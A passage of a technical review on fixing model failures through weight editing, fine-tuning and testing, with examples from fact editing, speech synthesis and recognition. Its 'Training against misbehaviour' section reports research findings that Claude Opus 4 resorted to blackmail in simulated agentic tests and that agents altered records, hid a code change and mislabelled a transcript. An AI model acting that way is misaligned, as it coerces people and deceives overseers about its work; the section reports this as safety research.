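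| Model | AlphaEdit, original question | AlphaEdit, paraphrase | Best rival editor, original question | Best rival editor, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 40.6% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.3% | 3.0% | 40.4% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7% | 2.3% | 54.6% | 47.6% |

The competing methods in this table do not include the team's own method, a form of fine-tuning. With that method, each of the three models answered about 99% of the original questions correctly.

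AlphaEdit's near-zero scores depend partly on the set-up. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B in batches of 100. The method scored 82.4% on the same benchmark, in a test that required the exact answer tokens. A developer could not assume either figure would hold for a new model.

### Negated questions and true-or-false checks

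Liu and colleagues also asked whether edited models use the rest of the sentence or merely connect a name with an answer. One edit changes a model's answer for the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the prompt ends in "is not".

After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B often gave the new answer even when the prompt had been negated, which made that answer wrong. It gave the new answer for 95.6% of the original prompts and 73.1% of the negated ones. On the ZsRE dataset, the figures were 94.2% and 87.5%. On one of the four datasets, however, the rate for negated prompts was only 4.2%. A prompt ending in "is not" is also an odd test, since thousands of completions would be acceptable and there is little to favour any one of them.

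The results of a true-or-false version are harder to dismiss. The team showed edited copies of Qwen2.5-7B the new fact as a statement and asked whether it was true. MEMIT's edits succeeded on 93.4% of the original prompts, but the model accepted only 37.3% of the corresponding statements. A model that guessed would accept about half, so the old fact apparently still influenced the answers.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that ROME and MEMIT work mainly by drawing the model's attention to the edited subject, which suppresses retrieval of the old fact without removing it. A question that retrieves the fact in another way could therefore still produce the old answer.

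### Facts that should change with the edited one

If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, several other answers ought to change as well. RippleEdits, a benchmark from 2024, tests such consequences. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses Prince to illustrate most of its categories, and *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for 100 single edits about well-known subjects:

| What the question tests | Example | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
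|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | 100% | 13.1% |
| A fact about the new answer | Profession of Prince's sibling | 48.2% | 25.6% |
| A logical consequence | Sibling of the new sibling | 21.0% | 18.8% |
| An indirect description of the subject | Sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0% | 0% |
| A fact that should stay the same | Mother of Prince | 59.7% | 22.0% |

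AlphaEdit's perfect score on other names shows that an edit can work for names besides the one it used, at least for famous people whose aliases the model already knows. AlphaEdit does much worse when the model must combine the new fact with other information. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the most challenging category, though indirect descriptions are even harder in these results.

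Both methods may have scored exactly zero because the edit is tied to one key in the store of keys and values, the key that the model computes when it reads "Prince". The question about Paisley Park Records never mentions him, so the model has to work out who the founder is, and it may do so only after the edited layer, too late for the edit to take effect. The zeros could also mean that this category had few questions or that the scoring was faulty.

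Most of these questions test portability rather than transfer to related inputs, so an edited model could answer them all correctly and still make other mistakes with the same cause.

### Decay over many edits

A deployed model would need new edits every week, and each one acts on weights that earlier edits have changed. In tests by Yang, Sun and colleagues, the average success rate of the six methods fell to 9.3% after 1,000 edits made one after another. ROME and MEMIT ended at 0.2% or less. When the team made 100 edits with MEMIT in five groups, later groups quickly damaged earlier edits, and the new edits also worked less and less well.

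AlphaEdit withstands more edits. Suresh and Hariharan found that it was stable up to about 3,000 edits, but by 5,000 all four models they tested had fallen to 48–49% on the two-answer test, roughly chance. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits.

One of Suresh and Hariharan's results is hard to believe. GPT-J, a model from 2021, scored 48.3% after 5,000 edits and 97.8% after 10,000. Even if all of the last 5,000 edits worked, the second score would require about 96% of the first 5,000 to work too, though fewer than half had passed the earlier test. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this is an artefact. They also found that edited models could generate incoherent text while scoring well on probability-based measures, and they could not fully separate the effects of editing from those of a fault in the published code.

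In practice, edits can still damage ordinary inputs despite the projection, and *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains why. In a real layer, ordinary keys use every direction at least slightly, so a true $P$ would remove the whole edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats the least-used directions as if ordinary keys didn't use them. In the two-dimensional example, this is like moving the ordinary input from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.02)$ without changing $P$. That input then receives $4 \times 0.02/16$, or 0.5%, of the correction.

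One such leak is harmless, but the leaks from 200 edits add up to a full correction if they all point in the same direction. Leaks in random directions mostly cancel, so it would take about 40,000 edits to do the same damage. Liu, Liu and Li measured the total leak over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and found that it grew steadily and often exceeded the leak from MEMIT, which has no projection.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, point to a further weakness. Some directions in the layer's output normally carry a very weak signal. If the signal in one direction is usually 0.01 and an edit adds 0.05, the change is five times the usual signal. They do not assume that these directions carry meaning, so their argument shows that edits can distort a model out of proportion to their size, but not that the distortion necessarily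 matters. In their experiments, however, editing the weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities.

### Repairs to the method and better measurements

Researchers have responded with new methods. BetaEdit restores a penalty for disturbing ordinary inputs, which AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary, and extends the projection to cover past edits. Liu, Liu and Li report that it still works after 10,000 edits on three models, while most editors have failed by then. In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) choose which layers to edit for each fact and derive the free directions from the weights, so they need no sample of ordinary inputs. They report up to 14% better average accuracy than earlier methods. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) also lists EvoEdit, which updates the set of free directions as edits accumulate.

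How much less damage these methods do is hard to tell, because the usual measure of damage is poor. It compares the edited model's answers to unrelated questions with reference answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that Llama-3-8B matched only about 33% of the reference answers in ZsRE before any edit. On the rest, it still got 37.6% of answer tokens right under teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens and so makes the later ones easier to predict. An edit could therefore change many of the model's answers without changing its score. They propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, which requires no reference answers and detects small changes.

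Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer that answer immediately. *CRANE* (2026) looks at models that handle images and reason in writing before they answer, and finds new kinds of failure. Some edits stop the model from reasoning before it answers. In other cases, the model's written reasoning includes arguments against the edited fact because it contradicts the model's other knowledge. Methods that changed the weights enough to generalise tended to stop the model from reasoning first, while methods that made shallower changes did not generalise.

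### Keeping the corrections outside the weights

Ren and colleagues also tested a simple alternative that stores new facts as text, finds the relevant one for each question, and adds it to the model's prompt. This did better than every weight-editing method in all the conditions they tried. Unlike a weight edit, it takes extra computation for each question, but a developer can add or delete a fact without changing the model.

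Work on pronunciation has also moved away from editing weights. Kurihara and colleagues leave the synthesiser's weights alone partly because changing them can reduce its quality. Singh, Singh and Mathur, who also co-wrote SonoEdit, keep corrections outside the weights in *FlowEdit* (2026). They warn that edits like SonoEdit's may interfere with one another as they accumulate.

FlowEdit starts from a recording of the correct pronunciation. It adjusts a small vector added to the word's text representation until the synthesiser's output matches the recording, which takes about 15 seconds. It then stores the vector under a key computed from the original word. When a later text contains a word with a similar key, FlowEdit adds the vector again.

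This approach reduced the phoneme error rate from 42.5% to 3.1% on 312 names from 18 language families and left other speech unchanged. After 200 successive corrections, the system retained 96.8% of its accuracy on the earlier ones. In a simulation with 10,000 stored corrections, the error rate rose to 6.8%, so storing many corrections also causes some interference. The comparison did not include SonoEdit.

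FlowEdit looks for similar keys instead of identical spellings, so a correction for "Linux" also helps with "Linux's". Its error rate on possessives was 6.2%, compared with 35.2% for a lexicon, and on compounds it was 10.8%, compared with 38.9%. FlowEdit therefore covers variants that a dictionary entry for "Benigni" misses, but they are still forms of the same name.

The stored corrections give limited evidence about whether a fix transfers to other names. If many names needed the same correction, their correction vectors would point in similar directions. On average the vectors were almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.07), although they formed loose groups for changes to vowels, consonants and stress. Most pairs in that average come from different languages, so Italian names with "gn" could still share a correction.

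## Fine-tuning on the failing cases

To fine-tune a model on its failures, a developer collects inputs that the model gets wrong, pairs them with the right outputs and continues training. The developer supplies only the examples, and training determines how the weights change, whereas a weight edit uses a formula to calculate the change. The fine-tuned model can learn a general correction, memorise the examples or get worse at something else, and success on the training examples doesn't show which of these happened.

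### How training on one name changes another

Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that makes the right answer to one example, $u$, more likely. That direction is the gradient of the answer's log probability. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, start from an estimate of how the same step changes the log probability of another answer, $o$:

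$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p(o) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p(u).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\theta$ denotes the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $u$ also makes $o$ more likely. If they are at right angles, $o$ stays the same, and if they point in opposite directions, $o$ becomes less likely. Lexicon entries are independent, so adding one doesn't affect any other name.

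Suppose only two of a synthesiser's weights matter for "Benigni". One affects how it reads "gn" in every word, and the other affects only this name. The table shows the effect of one training step on "Benigni", with a step size of 0.1, in two invented models:

| Name | Gradient in model A | Change in log probability | Gradient in model B | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benigni | (1, 2) | +0.5 | (2, 1) | +0.5 |
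| Mascagni | (1, 0) | +0.1 | (2, 0) | +0.4 |
| Wagner | (−1, 0) | −0.1 | (−2, 0) | −0.4 |

Model A mostly memorises the name "Benigni", while Model B learns something about "gn", which helps it with "Mascagni" but harms its performance on "Wagner". Both models improve equally on "Benigni", so a test on that name cannot distinguish them.

The choice of training data can shift this balance. With 50 different Italian names, every example moves the shared weight but each name's own weight moves only once per pass through the data, whereas repeating "Benigni" 50 times moves its own weight 50 times. Adding "Wagner", pronounced with a hard g, pushes the shared weight back. The model can then fit all the examples only by memorising them or by using a feature that distinguishes Italian names from the rest, if it represents one.

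Ren and colleagues describe two ways in which training on new examples causes forgetting. In a collision, one or a few updates sharply reduce the model's confidence in an existing answer. In erosion, many weak conflicts add up. Collisions come from updates with high "energy", a measure that is largest when the model was confident of a different answer:

$$E_u = 1 - 2p(y) + \sum_v p(v)^2.$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the correct token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the invented example where a recogniser gives "Lawrence" 93% and the correct "Lorenz" 7%, the energy is 1.73 out of a maximum of 2. Filtering out the most extreme updates reduces collisions, but a developer correcting confident errors needs many of those updates.

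### Street names in San Francisco

Zhou and colleagues recorded 78 people in the United States saying "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names, for a total of 2,262 recordings. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on the recordings, and counted spellings that sound the same, such as "Servantes" for "Cervantes", as correct. The models got the street name wrong 44% of the time on average. Together AI gives 39% in a summary of the study on its website and does not explain the difference.

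Whisper-large had a word error rate of 14% on general speech but got 27% of the street names wrong, according to Together AI. Accuracy was 64% for people who speak only English and 46% for those with another primary language. When the team looked up the wrong transcriptions on a map, the results were on average 1.26 miles from the intended street for the English-only speakers and 2.40 miles for the others.

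Putting all 29 names in the prompt still left about a quarter of the answers wrong, so Zhou and colleagues tried fine-tuning. They needed recordings of the names in many accents, which they tried to synthesise with XTTS, an open speech synthesiser that can imitate a voice from a sample. Their first attempt failed because when XTTS imitated a German speaker of English, it kept the voice but replaced the German accent with an American one.

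They then gave XTTS a sentence in another language that contained the English name, such as "Estoy en Washington". XTTS pronounced the whole sentence with Spanish sounds, including the name. A program extracted the word "Washington" from the audio, and the team checked each clip. XTTS supports 16 languages, so two voices per language and 29 names would give 928 clips, which fits the reported total of fewer than 1,000. The team used the clips to fine-tune Whisper-base, a small version of Whisper.

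The fix transferred well from synthetic voices to real ones. The body of the paper reports that accuracy rose by 116%, relative to the original model, for people whose primary language is not English, and by 60% for multilingual speakers. The abstract gives a gain of nearly 60% for the first group, so the size of their benefit is uncertain, though large either way. Together AI's summary says the method can reduce errors by up to 60%, which is different from a 60% gain in accuracy. If accuracy starts at 40%, a 60% relative increase brings it to 64% and reduces errors by only 40%.

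Speakers of languages missing from the synthetic data, such as Vietnamese, also benefited. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on other ways of speaking helped. A simpler explanation is that the model learned the 29 names, since everybody in the test said one of them. When the team trained a separate model on synthetic speech from each language, they found no evidence that a language's clips particularly helped its own speakers. These models improved by 12–18% on average, compared with 28% for the model trained on all 16 languages. The larger improvement could be due to greater variety or simply to more data.

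Transfer to new street names was weak. Training Whisper-base on other street names raised its accuracy on the San Francisco recordings from about 0.40 to 0.46, which the team calls largely unchanged. The 28% gain from training on the names in the test is presumably in percentage points, since a relative gain of that size would be hard to reconcile with gains of 60% and 116% for two of the three groups of speakers. If so, training on other names produced about a fifth of that gain.

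Training on other names helped most with the speakers whom the original model had transcribed worst, which suggests that the model learned more about accents than about names. Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, because speakers on whom one model does unusually badly will tend to do better with another, even if the two models are equally good.

Zhou and colleagues point out that many cities publish their street names, so a developer can train on the complete list. At 32 clips per name, a city with 2,000 streets would need 64,000 clips, which would take about 89 hours to check by ear at five seconds each. This is feasible for a city's street names but much less feasible for all the surnames in a country.

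The study reports no test of the fine-tuned model on ordinary speech. Such a test would be useful because the clips contained only street names, and the team trained until the loss fell to 0.01. If this is the usual average per token, the model gave the right tokens a probability of about 99%. A model that had merely learned to favour these 29 names would do well on the San Francisco recordings, but it might write "Geary" when somebody says "Gary".

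### Familiar sentences and synthetic voices

Other speech studies separate what fine-tuning teaches in general from what the model memorises. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, trained a recogniser on about 950 hours of speech from people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. Many volunteers had read the same sentences, so the team could test new speakers both on sentences from the training data and on new ones:

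| Sentences read by new speakers | Character error before | Character error after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 16.18% | 2.58% | 84% |
| New | 9.89% | 6.42% | 35% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped with new sentences, but a test that reused training sentences would have made the benefit look more than twice as large. Part of the difference comes from length, since many of the repeated sentences were short commands. When Nguyen and colleagues compared recordings of similar length, the fine-tuned model still made 1.7 times as many errors on new sentences as on repeated ones.

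As in the street-name study, fine-tuning helped most for the speakers whom recognisers had transcribed least accurately. On new sentences, it removed 20% of the errors for the mildest group and 41% for the most severe. Nguyen and colleagues avoided some of the regression to the mean by grouping speakers according to Whisper's errors and measuring improvement in a different recogniser.

Gains on synthetic speech can also overstate gains on real speech. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), training on imitated children's voices reduced the word error rate from 7.7% to 2.1% on synthetic test recordings, but only from 19.8% to 16.4% on recordings of real children. Training on real recordings from the same collection reduced the error rate on real children's speech to 8.8%, while training on synthetic speech based on another collection increased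 it to 26.5%.

The training method matters too. *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026) adapted a speech recogniser to banking calls, where its word error rate was initially 66.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 54 hours of synthetic speech lowered this to 36.7%, and most of the remaining errors were words that nobody had said. Reinforcement learning, in which the recogniser produces its own transcripts and training favours the more accurate ones, reached 22.1% with the same data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of real speech reached 10.3%.

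### Better translation, lost transcription

A regression test can miss severe damage if it covers only the task the developer was trying to improve. Jing, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector*, chose ten names that Whisper got wrong, including Voltaire and Neuschwanstein Castle. For each name, they trained a separate copy of the model to translate spoken Chinese into English, using more than 1,000 synthetic sentences.

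On new sentences with the same names, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 32 to 68. On general sentences it rose from 35.7 to 37.6, though this gain may partly come from fine-tuning on speech from the same synthesiser as the test recordings. But the fine-tuned models could no longer transcribe Chinese, which the original had done with a character error rate of about 10%, and a developer who checked only translation would have missed this.

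Jing and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance without further training. They took the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, kept only the largest changes and added those to the original model. This brought the average score on the ten sets of sentences to 65.5 and returned the average error in transcribing Chinese to 9.7%, its level before fine-tuning. Evidently, much of the damage came from weight changes that did little to help with the names. However, when they combined the changes for several names in one model, performance declined as they added more names.

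Fine-tuning on names can also damage the task itself, as it did in the SonoEdit comparison, where the synthesiser began to mispronounce common words.

### A few failing examples as a diagnosis

A small amount of fine-tuning can help show why a model fails. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models that did well on a standard test but badly on a "challenge" set of altered examples. They fine-tuned each model on a few altered examples, then tested it on others and on the original test.

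If the model now does well on both, its training data probably lacked such examples. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model's design. If the original score falls, the new examples conflict with the old ones in some way. (Inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced, is a different technique that adds a request for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model learns less of it.)

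Most of the models judged whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The last row concerns a model that answers questions about a passage:

| Alteration | Examples used for training | Share of the gap closed | Score on the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 100 | Over 90% | Stays high |
| Spelling errors | Various amounts | Little | Unchanged |
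| Sentences about quantities | 100 | All | Falls substantially |
| Misleading sentence added to the passage | 400 | Over 60% | Falls |

A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of the original training data, so a small fix can correct a whole class of failures if they share a simple cause. Because the test used new examples, the result shows that the fix transfers to related inputs.

The result on quantities shows how such transfer can mislead. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, so they examined the data. In 35% of the examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and the right answer for 95% of those was "neither". Three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. The model had probably learned such rules, which worked on other examples made in the same way but gave wrong answers on ordinary sentences. Likewise, the misleading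 sentence always came last in the passage, so a model could succeed by ignoring it.

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) later found the same trade-off with questions about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved results on other altered examples but worsened results on the original tests.

The method could also be useful for names. A developer could train a model on 100 Italian surnames, then test it on other Italian surnames and a sample of English ones. If performance improved on the Italian surnames and stayed the same on the English ones, the model had probably lacked examples of Italian spelling, and more of them would help.

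### Training compared with cleaning up the input

Fine-tuning is a poor remedy when the failure happens before the text reaches the trained part of the model. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, replaced words with emoji or added filler words such as "deadass" and "no cap" in the same kind of sentence-pair test. One remedy was to train on altered copies of the training examples. The other was a program that turned emoji back into words and deleted the filler before the model received the text. Accuracy for a small model called ELECTRA was:

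| Remedy | Original text | Emoji | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| Training on altered examples | 89.4% | 84.7% | 89.4% |
| Cleaning up the input | 89.1% | 88.7% | 82.4% |
| Both | 89.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |

ELECTRA's tokenizer replaces every emoji with the same "unknown" symbol, so the model cannot learn to tell them apart. The filler words do reach the model, and it learns to ignore them when trained on altered examples.

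The low score for cleaning up filler words is puzzling. Aluguvelly reports that the program removed every filler word, which should have restored the original sentences and therefore the original accuracy. The experiment also used the same nine filler expressions in training and testing, so it does not support Aluguvelly's suggestion that training would handle new slang better than a fixed list.

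Combining both remedies had no significant effect on the original text but caused some new errors on altered text. On sentences with emoji, it corrected 1,027 of the model's errors and introduced about 240 new ones, based on the reported ratio of 4.3 corrections to each new error.

### New facts and false answers

A developer might also try to fix wrong answers about little-known people by training on the correct answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how this affects a model's other knowledge. They asked a Google model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

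The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. When it had eventually learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. A model trained only on unknown facts had the following accuracy on facts that were not in its training data:

| Test questions | Training stopped early | Training continued until all facts learned |
|---|---|---|
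| Facts it had known reliably | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Facts it had not known | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| All questions | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Learning one set of unknown facts gave almost no help with other unknown facts, as one would expect when the facts are arbitrary. The damage, by contrast, spread widely. Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

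Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. If the training set is half known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything scores 36.4%. Early stopping avoids most of the harm because the model has not yet learned many of the unknown facts, but the fix was meant to teach those facts. Removing them from the training data has the same drawback. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later studies that found similar harm in long answers and in general instruction data.

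Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Training might teach the model to answer even when it doesn't know, new facts might displace old ones for lack of space, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To distinguish between them, the team taught a small model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

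The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on real places that it had known fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. With a million codes, it fell by no more than 4. A habit of guessing or a lack of space should have caused similar damage in both cases, so interference is the best explanation. The team then made names of intermediate realism and taught the model 10,000 of each kind:

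| Type of name | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with the same picture of keys and values that underlies weight edits. If $k_j$ is the key of the new place and $k_h$ the key of a known one, learning the new fact changes the known place's score for the answer $y$ by

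$$\delta_y = \eta\,\big(u_y \cdot (u_{a} - \bar u)\big)\,(k_j \cdot k_h).$$

Here $u_y$ is the output vector of $y$, $u_a$ is the output vector of the new fact's answer, and $\bar u$ is the average output vector weighted by the model's current predictions. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

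As with weight edits, the same overlap would help if both items needed the same correction, as "Benigni" and "Mascagni" do. The correct answers for Bergadena and Milan are different countries, so a change that spreads between them causes an error. Whether fine-tuning generalises well therefore depends on how similarly the model represents two items and whether they have the same correct answer.

Including ordinary data did not prevent forgetting. In the main experiment of Kaplan and colleagues, half of the training examples were facts the model already knew, yet its accuracy on other known facts still fell by about 15 points. Self-distillation reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. This method keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalises the new version when its output probabilities move away from the copy's.

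If the new facts are unimportant, a developer can instead train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A model trained this way learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93.1% accuracy on the known ones. Both methods also reduced forgetting when the training data was general instructions instead of isolated facts.

### Training against misbehaviour

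Developers of language models face a similar choice when a test reveals misbehaviour in an unusual situation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in a set of simulated scenarios where models acting on their own could do so. Anthropic attributes this largely to gaps in safety training. As with a rare name, the model had seen too few relevant examples and fell back on patterns from its earlier training.

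The most direct fix, training on scenarios like those in the test, reduced the measured misbehaviour but did not improve the results of a separate audit. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports Anthropic's finding that training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and that adding the ethical reasoning behind those responses cut it to 3%.

Another dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations achieved about the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the test. Because the conversations differ so much from the test scenarios, the model is unlikely to have learned just the test's surface features.

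Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, but that does not rule out related failures. Anthropic later published a broader search of simulated deployments, which found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

OpenAI has tested whether training on one subject improves results in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training* reports that the company mixed a small share of conversations about traits such as honesty and fairness into a model's reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health, including on tests for deception, and training without health or science data improved results in those subjects. The benchmarks probably overlap in what they measure, so the 44 improvements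 are not independent, but the transfer between subjects is harder to explain as memorisation.

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI cites research in which models that learned a narrow form of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, became misaligned more broadly. A few careless training examples could therefore do harm in unrelated situations.

Earlier training also affects how far a model extends an example. In an experiment at Anthropic, two models went through an added training stage based on different written descriptions of a model's values, then received identical fine-tuning data about cheese preferences. Each then applied the values from its own description to subjects such as art and transport. The cheese examples fit both sets of values, and the earlier stage determined which set each model inferred.

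### Examples that mark where a correction stops

When a set of failing examples is compatible with several rules, a developer can add examples that exclude the wrong rules. Forge, the system presented in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026), automates this. It first groups failures by cause. For example, an agent followed only five of six artists on Spotify and accepted only two of ten payment requests on Venmo. In both cases it had looked at only the first page of results, so Forge recorded one failure with two instances.

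Forge then has a language model write four kinds of new examples. In one case, a program had answered "Michael J. Fox" when the expected answer was his full name, Michael Andrew Fox. A positive example was a question about another actor's full name. A negative example was a question about Whoopi Goldberg's professional name, for which her full birth name would be wrong. A boundary example was the question about Fox, changed to be about his professional name, and a stress example added misleading information about other people with similar names. Yuan and Qian warn that with positive examples alone, the program may apply the correction too broadly or only to the original case.

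Forge mainly uses these examples to improve prompts, but they also helped when the researchers trained model weights by reinforcement learning, adding 4 to 8 points in all three comparisons.

For a synthesiser that mispronounces "Benigni", the positive examples would be other Italian names with "gn", such as "Mascagni", in several voices and sentences. "Agnew" and "Wagner" would be negative examples. "Signora" and "signal" would make a good boundary pair, because they begin with the same four letters but only "signora" has the Italian sound. A sentence that mentions both Benigni and Wagner would test whether the model can switch between the two pronunciations. The training data would still need ordinary speech, because none of these examples would keep the model from getting worse at words without "gn".

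## Testing a fix on inputs it was not made for

A developer who fine-tunes a synthesiser on Italian surnames can hold some surnames back from training and test whether the synthesiser pronounces them correctly. Even if it gets them all right, it may still fail on other surnames, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how many.

### What a run of passes rules out

Suppose the fixed system fails on a share $p$ of all inputs, and a tester draws $n$ of them at random. The chance that every one passes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

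$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 passes and no failures, the failure rate could still be about 10%, and after 2,000 it could be 0.15%. A telephone service that reads out a million names a month could pronounce all 2,000 names in a test correctly and still mispronounce 1,500 a month.

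The rule holds if the tester draws the inputs independently and at random from those the system will meet. Recordings of the same name are not independent. Zhou and colleagues made 2,262 recordings of only 29 street names. Even if a recogniser had transcribed every recording correctly, the right $n$ for other street names would have been 29, so the failure rate on those names could still be about 10%.

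The rule also assumes that nobody used the test inputs to make the fix. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) had a language model write 30 regular expressions, patterns that accept some strings of text and reject others. Each pattern had to classify 24 test strings correctly. If a pattern failed, the model saw up to four of the misclassified strings and tried again. All 30 patterns eventually passed.

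A program then tried up to 320 more strings per pattern, chosen to lie close to the boundary between valid and invalid strings. It found, for example, that a pattern meant to accept only seven or more letters also accepted strings with other characters around the letters. The model had up to two more chances to repair such mistakes, but seven of the 30 patterns still had some at the end. Passing a test of 24 random strings would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 12%, and passing was weaker evidence here because the model had kept revising until it passed. The revisions corrected 311 wrong verdicts but also made 99 right ones wrong.

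### Checking every legal input

Some models are small enough to test on every possible input. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied small networks with a restricted design that lets them be converted into readable Python code. In one task, the model receives between one and seven values, drawn from six symbols, and must output, for each value, how often it occurs. For [1, 5, 1, 2], the answer is [2, 1, 2, 1]. The team ran the model on all 335,922 possible inputs.

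One model got 42 of them wrong, or 0.0125%. A uniform random sample of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 78% of the time:

$$\left(1 - \frac{42}{335{,}922}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.78.$$

The tester would then see a perfect score. The $3/n$ rule would correctly give an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate, but that limit is twelve times the true rate and does not show where the failures are.

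In this model, every failing input contained some value six or seven times, and only 222 of the legal inputs do. A tester who suspected that failures involved high counts and drew only from those 222 would need 15 draws for a 95% chance of finding a failure. A tester who drew from all the inputs would need about 24,000.

Reading a model's code can suggest where to look. Lee and colleagues gave another model of the same design seven copies of the symbol 4. Its code counted seven correctly and then returned six, because the training data contained no example with the answer seven and the model could not output it. A missing answer can't explain 36 of the first model's 42 failures, since the highest count in those inputs was six, which that model could output. However, examples with such high counts were rare in training.

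The team then retrained the model from scratch five times, with high-count inputs making up 45% of the training examples. All five new models answered every legal input correctly, which rules out regressions on inputs of up to seven values. The result is weaker evidence that the fix transferred to related inputs, because so few high-count inputs exist that many of the 42 failing ones were probably in the new training data.

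The same kind of fix went wrong in a second task, sorting up to six values drawn from five symbols. After ordinary training, one model sorted six copies of 3 into a 1 followed by five 3s. The fix was aimed at such inputs, and it corrected all five of them (six copies of each symbol) in every run. But when the team checked all 19,530 legal inputs, the average number of failures had risen from 11 to 48. Further attempts gave mixed results:

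| Training examples | Failures in each of five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| 45% high-count | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| 30% high-count | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| 15% high-count | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 |
| Varied ordinary examples kept, 30% hard ones | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
| Varied ordinary examples kept, 50% hard ones | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

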